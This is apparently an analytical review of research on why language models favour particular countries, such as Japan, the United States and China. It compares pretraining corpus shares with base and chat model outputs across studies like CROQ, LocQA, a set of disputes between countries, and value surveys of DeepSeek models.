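A model that named countries in these proportions would mostly answer a German question with a German-speaking country and a Portuguese question with Brazil. Pretraining text is therefore a good candidate to explain why models name countries where the question's language is spoken, although post-training data in the same languages might have a similar skew.

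In English, Australia is fourth with 4.4% and Canada fifth with 3.4%. Japan is not in the top five, so its share is at most 3.4%, and the United States has at least 5.4 times as many documents. Yet chat models name Japan and the United States about equally often. Sharpening the overall shares would widen the gap, since squaring them raises the ratio from 5.4 to nearly 29. Sharpening could still make models name Japan more often if the base model already ranks Japan first on many questions, but we can't determine that from the overall shares.

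On this evidence, the simplest version of the idea that models inherit their bias from pretraining text fails for Japan in English. Anyone who argues that pretraining is the cause has to show that these shares either are wrong or measure the wrong thing.

### Are the shares wrong?

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if only 20,000 of the 100,000 English documents had both tags, random error on a share of 3.4% would be about a quarter of a percentage point either way, while Japan would need about 15 points more to match the United States.

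How the sample was selected is a more serious problem. Sahu and colleagues removed documents longer than 5,000 tokens, and long articles may well cover different countries from short web pages. Also, none of these chat models is known to have been trained on the exact mixture in CulturaX. Developers often filter web pages for quality and repeat the best ones, as with Olmo 3, and a filter that happened to prefer pages about Japan would raise Japan's share of the training text.

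Other collections give different rankings. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) searched the captions of a large image collection for country names and found China first, with about 1.8 million images, and the United States third. Captions are a poor guide to a language model's training text, but the result shows that a ranking from one collection may not hold in another. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix of languages in open-weight models' training data by identifying the language of text the models generated, and found a larger proportion of English than in Common Crawl. That makes the English row of the table the most important one, and giving it more weight does not improve Japan's ranking.

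The tags also vary in quality. On English documents, the tagging model agreed closely with human annotators about the country, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It scored only 0.27 on whether a document had cultural content and, if so, what type. We can therefore trust the country labels much more than the selection of documents to count.

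### Do they count the wrong thing?

A better defence is that a model asked about traditions doesn't draw on everything it has read about a country. What matters is how much of that text resembles an answer to the question:

P(country | question) ∝ P(country) × P(text like an answer to the question | country)

The first factor on the right is the country's overall share of the text. The second is the fraction of the text about that country that would suit the question. Japan can match the United States if its second factor is about five and a half times that of the United States. The multiple must be larger if Japan's share of the text is below 3.4%.

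This is plausible, because an American writing about a family dinner seldom explains that this is how people eat in America, while an English page about dinner in Japan often presents it as a Japanese custom. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The United States is among the cultures that Dolma mentions most, but about 96% of OLMo-7B's responses to a prompt about an American neighbour's clothing were generic items such as jeans, and only 3% were memorised as American. The model's training data had plenty of text about American clothes, but little of it tied them to America. Japan was among the five cultures with the highest percentage of memorised responses for both food and clothing.

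A study of music also suggests that the type of question matters. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025), two models asked for "Top 100" lists almost never mentioned Asia or Africa. Overall frequency in the pretraining text can't explain why Japan leads on questions about culture but is almost absent from these lists. The difference could arise because models draw on different text for each type of question, or because they learned different habits for each in post-training.

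The CulturaX shares weaken this defence, because they already leave out documents tagged as having no cultural content, and Japan still isn't in the top five. But the tagging counts currency, named entities and political opinions as cultural content, along with festivals and customs, so many ordinary American pages would qualify. A narrower count is possible, because Sahu and colleagues released their tagged data and gave cultural facts and traditions a separate tag. If Japan's share of the English documents with that tag were close to that of the United States, the mismatch would largely disappear. If it stayed near 3%, pretraining text would be a much less likely source of the preference. The defence also implies that a base model already favours Japan on the questions where its chat version does.

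### Following a bias from corpus to chat model

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) measured gender bias in a pretraining corpus, Dolma, and in a model trained on it, before and after post-training. For each of 220 occupations, the study retrieved up to 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted how often gendered words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The study then generated over three million texts about people in these jobs with three versions of OLMo-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and the final chat model, which had also had preference tuning with DPO.

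The figures below are percentage points. They give the share of each model's texts that were about women, minus the female share in Dolma.

| Sector | Base model | After SFT | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Business and finance | −6.2 | +16.5 | +46.2 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
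| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model's representation of women across occupations correlated strongly with Dolma's, though it wrote about women even less than the corpus did. After post-training, the correlation was moderate to low, and the final model over-represented women in most occupations. Part of the original pattern remained, since women's representation increased far less in construction and repair than in science.

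The post-training data contained more men than women too. In the SFT data, 61% of the gendered associations were male. In the preference data, the preferred answers also leaned male, but less than the rejected ones (an average imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this contrast pushed the model towards women. If they are right, post-training data can create a preference that can't be found by simply counting mentions, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. Someone looking for the source of Japan's popularity would have to compare how often Japan appears in preferred and rejected answers.

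The base model completed fragments such as "The plumber works", while the tuned models followed instructions such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber", so the change after SFT mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. The corpus figures count words within sentences, but the model figures count whole texts and discard any that mention both genders, which could explain some of the base model's extra 8.5 points. The results for gender also may not apply to countries, because developers deliberately try to reduce gender bias, but nobody is known to have tuned a model to mention a country such as Japan more often.

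### What a correlation leaves open

Even a very high correlation between how often countries appear in pretraining text and how often a model names them would not show where Japan's prominence comes from. Suppose a model ranks 50 countries exactly as its pretraining text does, except that it moves Japan from tenth place to first. The rank correlation is still 0.996. Because one country's move hardly affects the correlation, it has to be read alongside the results for each country.

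A correlation may also have a cause outside pretraining. If many English speakers are interested in Japan, they will write web pages about it, ask chatbots about it and perhaps rate answers about it highly. Mentions of Japan in pretraining text would then correlate with a chat model's references to it even if post-training alone had caused the model to favor Japan. This is less of a problem for base models, and Schwöbel and colleagues used base models when they found a correlation between how often a country is mentioned and the probability the model gives it. But other things that vary with a country's mentions could explain that correlation, including how varied the text about the country is and how often it appears next to other countries.

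A missing correlation is just as hard to interpret, because it may mean that pretraining text isn't the source or only that researchers counted the wrong documents, as the Arabic place names show. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that answers are more diverse in languages with more web text, but this doesn't help here because they compared languages rather than countries.

The direct test is to remove or add documents and train again, which researchers can afford only for small models pretrained from scratch. *Influence methods* try to estimate the result without retraining. For a training document z and an answer y to a prompt x, a standard approximation of the influence is

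I(z, y) ≈ (1/N) · ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

where N is the number of training documents. Each ∇ is a gradient, a list of how much a log-probability would change with each of the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Roughly, the influence is large if changing the parameters to make z more probable also makes y more probable. To study a default, one would calculate it for the difference between log p(Japan) and log p(United States), since a document that makes both answers likelier to the same degree explains nothing.

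In principle, this could put a web page about Kyoto and an SFT answer about Kyoto on a common scale, which a keyword search can't do. But H has billions of rows and columns for a model like OLMo-7B, so researchers have to simplify it heavily. The formula also treats training as one process with one loss, whereas a chat model goes through several stages with different objectives. Finally, it estimates the effect of a small change, so adding up the influences of single documents could give the wrong answer for a large change, such as removing every document about Japan.

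## Do chat models name different countries from their base models?

In English, chat models do name different countries from their base models. In the study that introduced the CROQ questions, the chat versions of eight open-weight models mentioned Japan in about 26% of the questions they answered, compared with about 14% for the base versions. Mentions of the United States stayed roughly level, at 28% for the base models and 26% for the chat models. The results differed greatly between model families, and the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned China much more often than the base versions did.

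### How CROQ works

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues built CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions) by dividing culture into 11 domains and 66 subtopics, from jewellery to trade. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers removed repetitions and accidental mentions of places by hand. They then asked models the remaining 1,320 questions in 24 languages.

The mix of topics affects which country comes first. The chat models favoured the United States on two topics, geography and the economy, which cover 13 of the 66 subtopics. The United States would probably have had a larger share if there had been more questions about industry and fewer about crafts, for example.

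The researchers counted countries by having GPT-4o-mini list up to five countries or states that each answer named or clearly implied. They checked its output by hand on 264 answers in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and it got the country right in over 98% of them. It was less accurate when it also had to identify the region, at 86% in Basque. They did not check the other 20 languages. Since one answer can mention several countries, the percentages for different countries can add up to more than 100.

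### What chat models name in 24 languages

The researchers first tested eight chat models from different developers: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Qwen3-Next. The share of prompts that led to an own-country reference ranged from 43% to 78% across models, and from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese across languages.

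Excluding own-country references, the models mentioned Japan an average of 577 times per language, out of 10,560 prompts, compared with 414 for the United States, 197 for India and 170 for China. Five of the eight models named Japan more often than the United States, two named the United States more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named each 1,493 times. The counts are therefore less uniform than the paper's title implies by describing "all" language models as obsessed with Japanese culture.

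Excluding own-country references also tilts the comparison towards Japan. Japan's average includes English prompts, which produced 2,893 mentions of Japan, while the United States' average excludes them. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan averages 471 mentions and the United States 399. Japan is ahead in 11 of these languages, including Chinese, Russian, German and French, and the United States in the other 11, including Korean, Persian, Swahili and Bengali. Chinese and Russian account for 86% of Japan's remaining lead.

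The preference for Japan is therefore stronger in some languages than in others. It is very clear in English, where these eight models mentioned Japan in 28% of the questions they answered and the United States in 20%, even though the United States counts as an own-country reference in English.

### Why the link with web text doesn't settle the cause

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared each language's share of a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot with the number of different places that the chat models named in that language. Across the 24 languages, the rank correlation was 0.84. The models named an average of 157 different places in English, which makes up 45% of the crawl, and 38 in Amharic, which makes up 0.003%.

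A shortage of data in either pretraining or post-training could produce this correlation, because all eight models had been through both stages. Common Crawl is the main source of most pretraining text, so languages with little web text also have little pretraining data. They probably also have few post-training examples and few people available to rate answers.

The number of places a model names also depends on how often its answers refer to places outside the language's own countries. In English, 7,145 answers didn't refer to the language's own countries, compared with 1,905 in Hausa. The models would therefore name fewer places in Hausa even if they chose among foreign countries in the same way in both languages.

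The amount of web text does not determine the result either. Hindi's share of the crawl is about seven times Galician's, but the models named only about half as many places in Hindi (56 against 113). In Bengali, Qwen3-Next named 20 places and Llama 4 Maverick named 116. Differences this large between models in the same language must come from something the developers did differently, in pretraining or afterwards.

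Comparing languages could help explain why a model names more countries in English than in Amharic, but not why it picks Japan over Peru in either language.

### Eight base models and their chat versions

For more direct evidence, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. They asked the same 1,320 questions as before, but only in English. The base models, unlike the chat models, also saw a few example questions with answers.

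On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 in the base models to 341 in the chat models, and mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343. The paper concludes that post-training moves models towards both countries. However, the average number of unanswered questions also fell, from 243 to 13, and a model that answers more questions has more chances to mention any country. Dividing each country's mentions by the number of answered questions removes this effect.

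The table gives the percentage of answered questions in which each model mentioned each country, first for the base version and then for the chat version. The last row uses the average counts.

| Model | Unanswered questions | Japan, % | United States, % | China, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 354 → 14 | 17 → 31 | 15 → 30 | 9 → 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 783 → 13 | 44 → 32 | 36 → 25 | 22 → 3 |
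| Gemma-2-9B | 30 → 19 | 10 → 21 | 25 → 17 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 28 → 9 | 8 → 19 | 16 → 22 | 5 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 → 14 | 8 → 18 | 12 → 44 | 6 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 265 → 16 | 9 → 25 | 36 → 23 | 3 → 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 248 → 12 | 17 → 37 | 37 → 19 | 3 → 11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 182 → 10 | 16 → 26 | 53 → 29 | 6 → 15 |
| Average | 243 → 13 | 14 → 26 | 28 → 26 | 6 → 7 |

The increase in mentions of Japan remains after the correction. The questions that the base models failed to answer also can't explain it, because the base versions of the two Gemma models and Mistral-7B answered nearly all of them. Even if every question they left unanswered had produced a mention of Japan, the chat versions would still have mentioned it at least 55% more often.

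Japan's share of all mentions of the twelve countries that the paper reports separately is higher in the chat model than in the base model in all eight pairs. Llama-3.1-70B appears to be an exception if we instead count the percentage of answers that mention Japan, which falls from 44% to 32%. But its base version tended to list several countries when it answered, which raises the percentage for all of them. It made 2.3 mentions of the twelve countries per answer, compared with 0.8 for the chat version, and Japan's share of those mentions rises from 19% to 40%. The base version also left 59% of the questions unanswered.

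The average increase for the United States, however, comes from the higher answer rate. Its rate of mention per answered question falls from 28% to 26%, while its share of mentions of the twelve countries rises from 31% to 33%. Neither change is large enough to suggest a general shift towards the United States.

The order of the countries also changes. The United States was the most mentioned of the twelve countries in six of the eight base models, India in one (Llama-3.1-8B) and Japan in one (Llama-3.1-70B). Among the chat versions, Japan came first in five and the United States in three. These results don't fit simple inheritance, in which post-training leaves the references roughly as they were.

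Still, the base models already mentioned countries in different proportions from web text. In the English sample that Sahu and colleagues tagged, the United States had at least 5.4 times as many culturally relevant documents as Japan. The base models mentioned the United States only about twice as often as Japan, and the chat models mentioned the two equally often. So mentions of Japan seem to rise relative to those of the United States both between the text and the base model and during post-training, and the first rise is at least as large as the second.

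This comparison is rough, because the sample is not the text these models learned from and the examples in the base models' prompts may have influenced their answers. Still, it is some evidence that base models also name Japan unusually often. If the ratios are approximately right, an explanation of Japan's prominence in chat models has to cover both pretraining and post-training.

### Four families, four patterns

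The paper describes a sharp increase in references to both Japan and the United States across all the model families. But for the United States, even the raw counts fall in four of the eight pairs (Gemma-2-9B and all three Qwen models).

Post-training made the Llama models mention Japan and the United States more often, at the expense of other countries. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned India in 21% of its answers before post-training and 9% afterwards, while the shares for Japan and the United States each roughly doubled. Japan was slightly ahead of the United States in both Llama base models and both chat versions, so post-training gave it no clear advantage over the United States in these models.

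Gemma's references to Japan also roughly doubled, but its references to the United States fell in the 9-billion-parameter model and rose in the larger one. In Mistral-7B, the main change after post-training was that references to the United States rose from 12% to 44% of answers. References to Japan rose too, but the United States' lead over Japan widened.

The Qwen chat models named the United States less often than their base models did, and named Japan and China more often. In Qwen2.5-7B, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310, close to the 321 for Japan. In all five pairs of base and chat models from other developers, mentions of China fell, from an average of 85 to 27.

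Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe the overall change as homogenisation that overrides differences between developers, and they cite Qwen as an example. The rise in Qwen's mentions of Japan fits that description, but the rise in its mentions of China looks more like a pull towards the developer's own country. Bladon and Bent also find such a pull when they ask models to take sides between countries. It is not universal, since mentions of France fell from 41 to 18 in the model from Mistral AI, a French company. Qwen could show both effects, because a developer might combine widely shared post-training data with its own.

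China's rise is also difficult to explain by sharpening alone. Qwen2.5-7B's base version mentioned China in 3% of its answers and the chat version in 24%. To reach 24% by sharpening, China would have had to be the base model's top answer on about a quarter of the questions. Its probability on those questions could have averaged at most about 13%, because its average across all questions was 3%. China could still have ranked first if the remaining probability was spread over many countries, but that is not very plausible for a model that mentioned the United States in 36% of its answers. A preference in the post-training data or among the raters is a simpler explanation.

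The same calculation is much less restrictive for Japan, because an average of 14% across all questions is compatible with a probability of over 50% on a quarter of them. Sharpening could therefore account for Japan's average rise without any new preference for Japan, but the published totals aren't enough to tell whether it does.

### Does post-training narrow the range of places?

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report that normalised entropy is lower after post-training in all the models, which they interpret as a loss of cultural diversity. Their table contains an exception, Gemma-2-9B, where it rises from 0.70 to 0.71. The choice of divisor used to normalise the entropy matters much more than this tiny difference.

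Their scores are consistent with dividing by the logarithm of the number of places each model named. If the divisor were instead the logarithm of 195, for a fixed list of countries, the Mistral-7B base model's score of 0.81 would mean that its references were as evenly spread as if it had named 72 places equally often. That is hard to believe, because the model named only 91 places and mentioned twelve of them a total of 720 times in 1,268 answers.

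With this divisor, a model can spread its references more widely and still get a lower score. Undoing the division gives a fairer comparison. If a model named K places and has a normalised entropy of H, then

effective number of places = K^H

The effective number of places is the number of equally popular places that would give the same entropy. For the base version of Gemma-2-27B it is 80^0.77, or about 29, and for the chat version it is 154^0.73, or about 40. The chat version's references are therefore spread more widely, even though its normalised entropy is lower (0.73, compared with 0.77 for the base version).

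| Model | Places named | Normalised entropy | Effective number of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 39 → 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 43 → 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 24 → 33 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 29 → 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 39 → 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 147 → 150 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 35 → 22 |
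| Qwen2.5-32B | 142 → 118 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 25 → 18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 27 → 18 |

The paper's conclusion holds for six of the eight pairs, where the effective number of places falls by 22% to 37%. In both Gemma models it rises by about a third. Rounding can't explain the rise, since it changes each figure by less than 3%.

After post-training, Gemma-2-27B favoured Japan more but also named a wider variety of places. Its mentions of Japan rose from 100 to 250 and of the United States from 202 to 285, while the number of different places it named nearly doubled. Mentions of the other ten countries that the paper reports, such as India, China and France, fell from 495 to 275 in total. A preference for Japan and a general loss of variety are therefore separate effects, even though post-training produced both in most of these models.

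### Newer models

All eight pairs date from 2024, and the chat models in the 24-language test date from 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated either test on 2026 models. Some other studies ask models for a place or a person without specifying the country, but their tasks differ too much from CROQ to confirm or refute its results.

The broadest study, *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026), had 23 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as age or religion, and the model supplied the rest. The characters usually came from a region where people speak the language of the prompt. In Hindi, 84% came from South Asia, and in Portuguese, 80% came from Latin America.

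In English, only 2.5% of the characters came from East Asia, which includes Japan, compared with 33% from North America and 37% from Latin America. The prompts may have dictated part of that 2.5%, because they could specify a character's region of origin. That would have made each region compulsory in 36 of the 2,844 stories per model and language, or 1.3%. Chat models' tendency to name Japan as an example of a culture evidently doesn't extend to the characters in their stories. This tendency may also have weakened in newer models, and only a repeat of CROQ could rule that out.

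A model can assume yet another country for its user. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), models had to infer a user's background from a conversation. When there were no clues, they mostly answered "unknown", and those that named a country tended to choose the United States. Llama and Gemini 3.1 gave the most varied answers, with notable shares for Japan, the United Kingdom and India. Yet the models generally gave prices in dollars but assumed metric units, which Americans seldom use in everyday life. One model's defaults can therefore match different countries.

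People have preferences too. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) asked people and chat models to choose a successful country and write about it. People chose an Asian country 47% of the time, and the models did so between 57% and 100% of the time. The models exaggerated a choice that was already popular, as sharpening would predict. However, the figures are for Asia as a whole, and the word "successful" may have steered both groups. When asked to name Olympic swimmers, people named more Asian ones than any of the models did, so the models don't simply favour Asia.

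None of these studies compares base and chat versions, but *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) does so for the choice between American and British English in five model families, including Llama and Gemma. In every family, the model predicted American sentences more easily than British ones, and the gap was larger after post-training. This change is more consistent than the change in references to the United States, which suggests that a model's language can become more American without the model naming the country more often.

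That paper also warns that its pairs differ in both their post-training data and their procedures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any single intervention. The CROQ pairs have the same limitation. Base models also need specially designed prompts to give coherent answers. For this reason, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) left them out of its main comparison of training stages and tested them separately.

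## Does the same change appear in local facts and in judgements between countries?

Post-training also changes models' answers about local facts and their judgements of disputes between countries, but the changes don't all favour the same country. On local facts, chat models include the answer that is right for the United States more often than base models do. In disputes, post-training moves Alibaba's Qwen strongly towards China and the American and French models away from it. Neither task shows the shift towards Japan that appears in open questions about culture. In disputes, Qwen's chat model sides against Japan more strongly than against any other country in the test.

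### Local facts with no country named

Mor-Lan and colleagues built a test called LocQA from 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the national currency. The questions never name a country, so their language is the only clue to which one is meant. Bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and found the answers for each country where at least a million people speak the language natively. Spanish has 20 such countries, including the United States, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The 49 pairs of language and country give 44 × 49 = 2,156 answers.

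The US bias score covers the 11 languages other than English:

US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share of local answers that equal the US answer

Subtracting the second share corrects for coincidence. The dataset gives 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may be right about Indonesia. Suppose a language corresponds to one country, whose answers match the US answers on three out of ten questions. A model that always gives the local answer scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, while a model that includes the US answer on five questions scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. When a language corresponds to several countries, the second share is the average across them.

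The 32 models scored 0.24 on average, which is the 50% of responses that included the US answer minus the 26% expected by coincidence. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. They also varied by topic, from 0.30 for questions about the state and its services to 0.05 for questions about law.

A second score, regional bias, compares countries that share a language. It divides each country's share of the matches between model responses and local answers by the share expected from the dataset. A score of 1 is neutral, and 2 means the country's answers turn up twice as often as expected. In French, for example, France scored above 1, while Haiti and Mali scored below it. A model's overall regional bias is the average distance of these scores from 1.

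Mor-Lan and colleagues then compared base and chat versions of about a dozen open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. The prompts for both versions began with three questions with short answers that are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2. In every family, the chat models had a higher US bias, meaning they gave the US answer more often. Their regional bias tended to be lower, meaning they treated countries that share a language more evenly.

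US bias was also higher in larger models, base and chat alike. Post-training is therefore unlikely to be its only source.

### Longer lists or a stronger preference?

Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both the rise in US bias and the fall in regional bias to chat models' tendency to list several answers, often including the United States. Chat models gave more valid answers per question than base models, and this increase correlated with the rise in US bias (r = 0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was weaker (r = 0.47) and could be due to chance (p = 0.146).

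The responses they found fit this account. Asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave South Korea's +82, then +1 for the United States and Canada and +81 for Japan. On average, 17.5% of responses added an unneeded US answer to a correct local one. In 6.5%, the US answer replaced the local one, as when a model answered a French question about the signing of "the constitution" with the US Constitution and the year 1787. A further 8.7% gave an answer that matches the US one and is valid for some of the countries that use the language.

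However, the US bias score counts any response that includes the US answer, no matter how many other answers it includes. Longer lists can therefore raise the score even if the model doesn't favor the United States. If a language has four countries with different answers, and one of those answers matches the US answer, the expected share is 0.25.

| Answers given, chosen at random | Chance of including the US answer | US bias |
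|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The effect is especially large in Spanish. The United States is one of the 20 Spanish-speaking countries in the dataset, so a complete response always includes the US answer. The correlation of 0.95 may also be partly an artifact, since adding the US answer to a response can both raise the score and lengthen the list.

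The score also covers only one foreign country, the United States. The model that judged the responses checked only for local answers and the US answer, so Japan's +81 in the Korean example had no effect on any score. If chat models added Japan, Britain and the United States equally often, LocQA would record only the United States. The dataset already contains Japan's answers, so researchers could calculate a "Japan bias" for the 11 languages other than Japanese. If Japan bias rose as much as US bias after post-training, the models would just be listing more countries. This score would also show whether Japan's prominence in cultural questions extends to facts.

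The paper also checks for a related problem, evasive responses. Models that gave a concrete answer more often had a higher US bias (r = 0.80), as expected, since a vague response can't include the US answer. When the researchers left out responses with no concrete answer, the ranking of the models stayed similar (rank correlation 0.81). However, this check still treats a response with one answer the same as a response with six.

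A better test would make base and chat models give only one answer. If the chat models still gave the US answer more often, they would have a stronger preference for it, but if the difference disappeared, the longer lists would explain it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* comes closest. It tested seven chat models on 60 questions about law and public services. When the instructions asked for a "single best response", 74.5% of the answers in English followed US rules and 53.3% of those in Chinese followed Chinese rules. The annotator put responses that compared several countries in a separate category, so a long list couldn't count as a US answer. But the study tested no base models, so it can't show what post-training changed.

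Researchers could test this with less work by reanalyzing existing LocQA responses. They could count only the first answer in each response, or check whether chat models give the US answer without a correct local one more often than base models do. Longer lists of answers can't explain an increase in such responses. Until someone runs one of these checks, LocQA is good evidence that post-training makes US answers appear more often in languages other than English, but not that it makes models prefer them.

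### Taking sides in a dispute

Bladon and Bent avoided the problem of lists by making models choose between two countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down. The first blames a navigation error, and the second says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers wrote 79 such scenarios and filled them with all 28 pairs of eight countries. They reversed the order of the countries and balanced the roles so that neither being named first nor being the aggressor would give a country an advantage.

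Models chose which country in each scenario had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which the two answers named different countries in at least 70% of model-language combinations. The effects had the same direction under a looser cutoff that keeps 75 scenarios.

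Because the score uses the probabilities of the two answers, it can detect a preference even when a model would nearly always give the same answer:

score for China = log P(China) − log P(other country)

A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against it. These are the scores with English prompts:

| Model | Developer's country | Base | Chat | Change |
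|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | −0.7 to −0.8 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | −0.2 to −0.3 | −1.01 | −0.7 to −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

(The approximate figures for Llama and Gemma follow from the range and average that the paper reports.)

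Post-training moved Qwen from nearly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, multiplying the odds by about 21. Six of the seven families moved towards the developer's side, defined as towards China for Chinese companies and away from China for the others. If the directions were random, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also uses the size of the changes, gives p = 0.032.

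Two of the base scores are doubtful, though. Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either answer, and GLM's behaved so differently from the other base models that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instruction data. Without these two families, four of the remaining five move towards the developer's side, and the same t-test gives a p-value of about 0.17. The pattern is suggestive, but more model families are needed to test it.

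Post-training moved 01.AI's Yi slightly away from China, unlike the other Chinese models. This shift appeared only after a correction for how Yi formats its answers. In disputes between countries, Yi's chat model clearly favours China over the United States and slightly favours it over Japan, but it favours the other five countries over China.

The Western models also do not consistently side with their own countries. They favoured China's opponent least when it was the United States, and more when it was Indonesia, Canada or Australia. A preference for the United States in Llama and Gemma would predict the opposite. Mistral's chat model sided against France in English (−1.46) and for it in French (+0.45). These models are therefore more accurately described as leaning away from China than towards their developer's country. Only Qwen ends up clearly favouring its developer's country when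 the prompt is in English.

All seven base models also have negative scores for China. Most of the scores are close to zero, and Qwen's is not significantly different from zero, but the models may share a slight preference from pretraining.

### How robust is Qwen's preference?

Qwen favours China about as strongly on routine subjects as on politically sensitive ones. Its average score was +3.10 for scenarios about sovereignty, internal affairs, technology controls and nuclear programmes, and +3.09 for scenarios about more routine subjects such as airspace and trade. When the researchers told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, about half of the preference remained.

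Qwen's preference for China was much weaker when it explained its reasoning before answering. Its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its written choices were split almost evenly between China and the other country because it tended to choose whichever came second. Someone reading Qwen's answers would therefore notice less of a preference than the probabilities suggest. In the same test, Gemma's score for China fell from −1.01 to −4.65, so the size of these preferences depends heavily on how the model has to answer.

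Bladon and Bent also replaced the real countries with invented ones. Of eight names, Qwen's chat model rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest (+0.88) and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest (−1.03), while Mistral's rated "Bretherland" highest. This suggests that the preference doesn't depend entirely on stored facts about real governments. But Zhaodong is a real city in north-eastern China, so the name has real associations. They tested only chat models, so the results don't show whether the base models already linked these names to different sides.

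Bladon and Bent don't claim to know which part of post-training caused the changes, because the developers don't publish enough detail. They also can't tell whether anyone intended the changes, since training for helpfulness or harmlessness could shift a model's judgements of countries as a side effect. A model that sides with China might be repeating how its training text discusses such disputes rather than making its own judgement. Their scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese models are likely to have their strongest preferences.

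### DeepSeek's American answers

Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek mostly don't answer surveys about values the way Chinese people do. This suggests that post-training doesn't generally give models their developer's outlook.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which produces six scores for a society, including one for individualism and one for acceptance of hierarchy. They added up the differences between a model's six scores and a country's. With the default instructions, both DeepSeek models were much closer to the United States:

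| Model and prompt | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 68.5 | 298.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Chinese | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Chinese, told that it is from China | 63.25 | 243.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, English | 76.25 | 245.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese | 145.25 | 195.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese, told that it is from China | 102 | 221.5 |

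Prompts in Chinese moved both models towards China, but telling them in Chinese that they were average people from China moved them back towards the United States. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came much closer to China when prompted in Chinese, at a distance of 89.25.

*The American Ghost in the Machine*, by the same two researchers, put DeepSeek-V3.1 at a distance of 258 from China, similar to the earlier result. But American companies' models didn't always resemble Americans. Of the six countries tested, Iran was the closest to both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The exact distances should be treated with some caution. The researchers adjust each score with a constant that depends on the range of results from all the models tested, so adding or removing models can change how American a given model appears.

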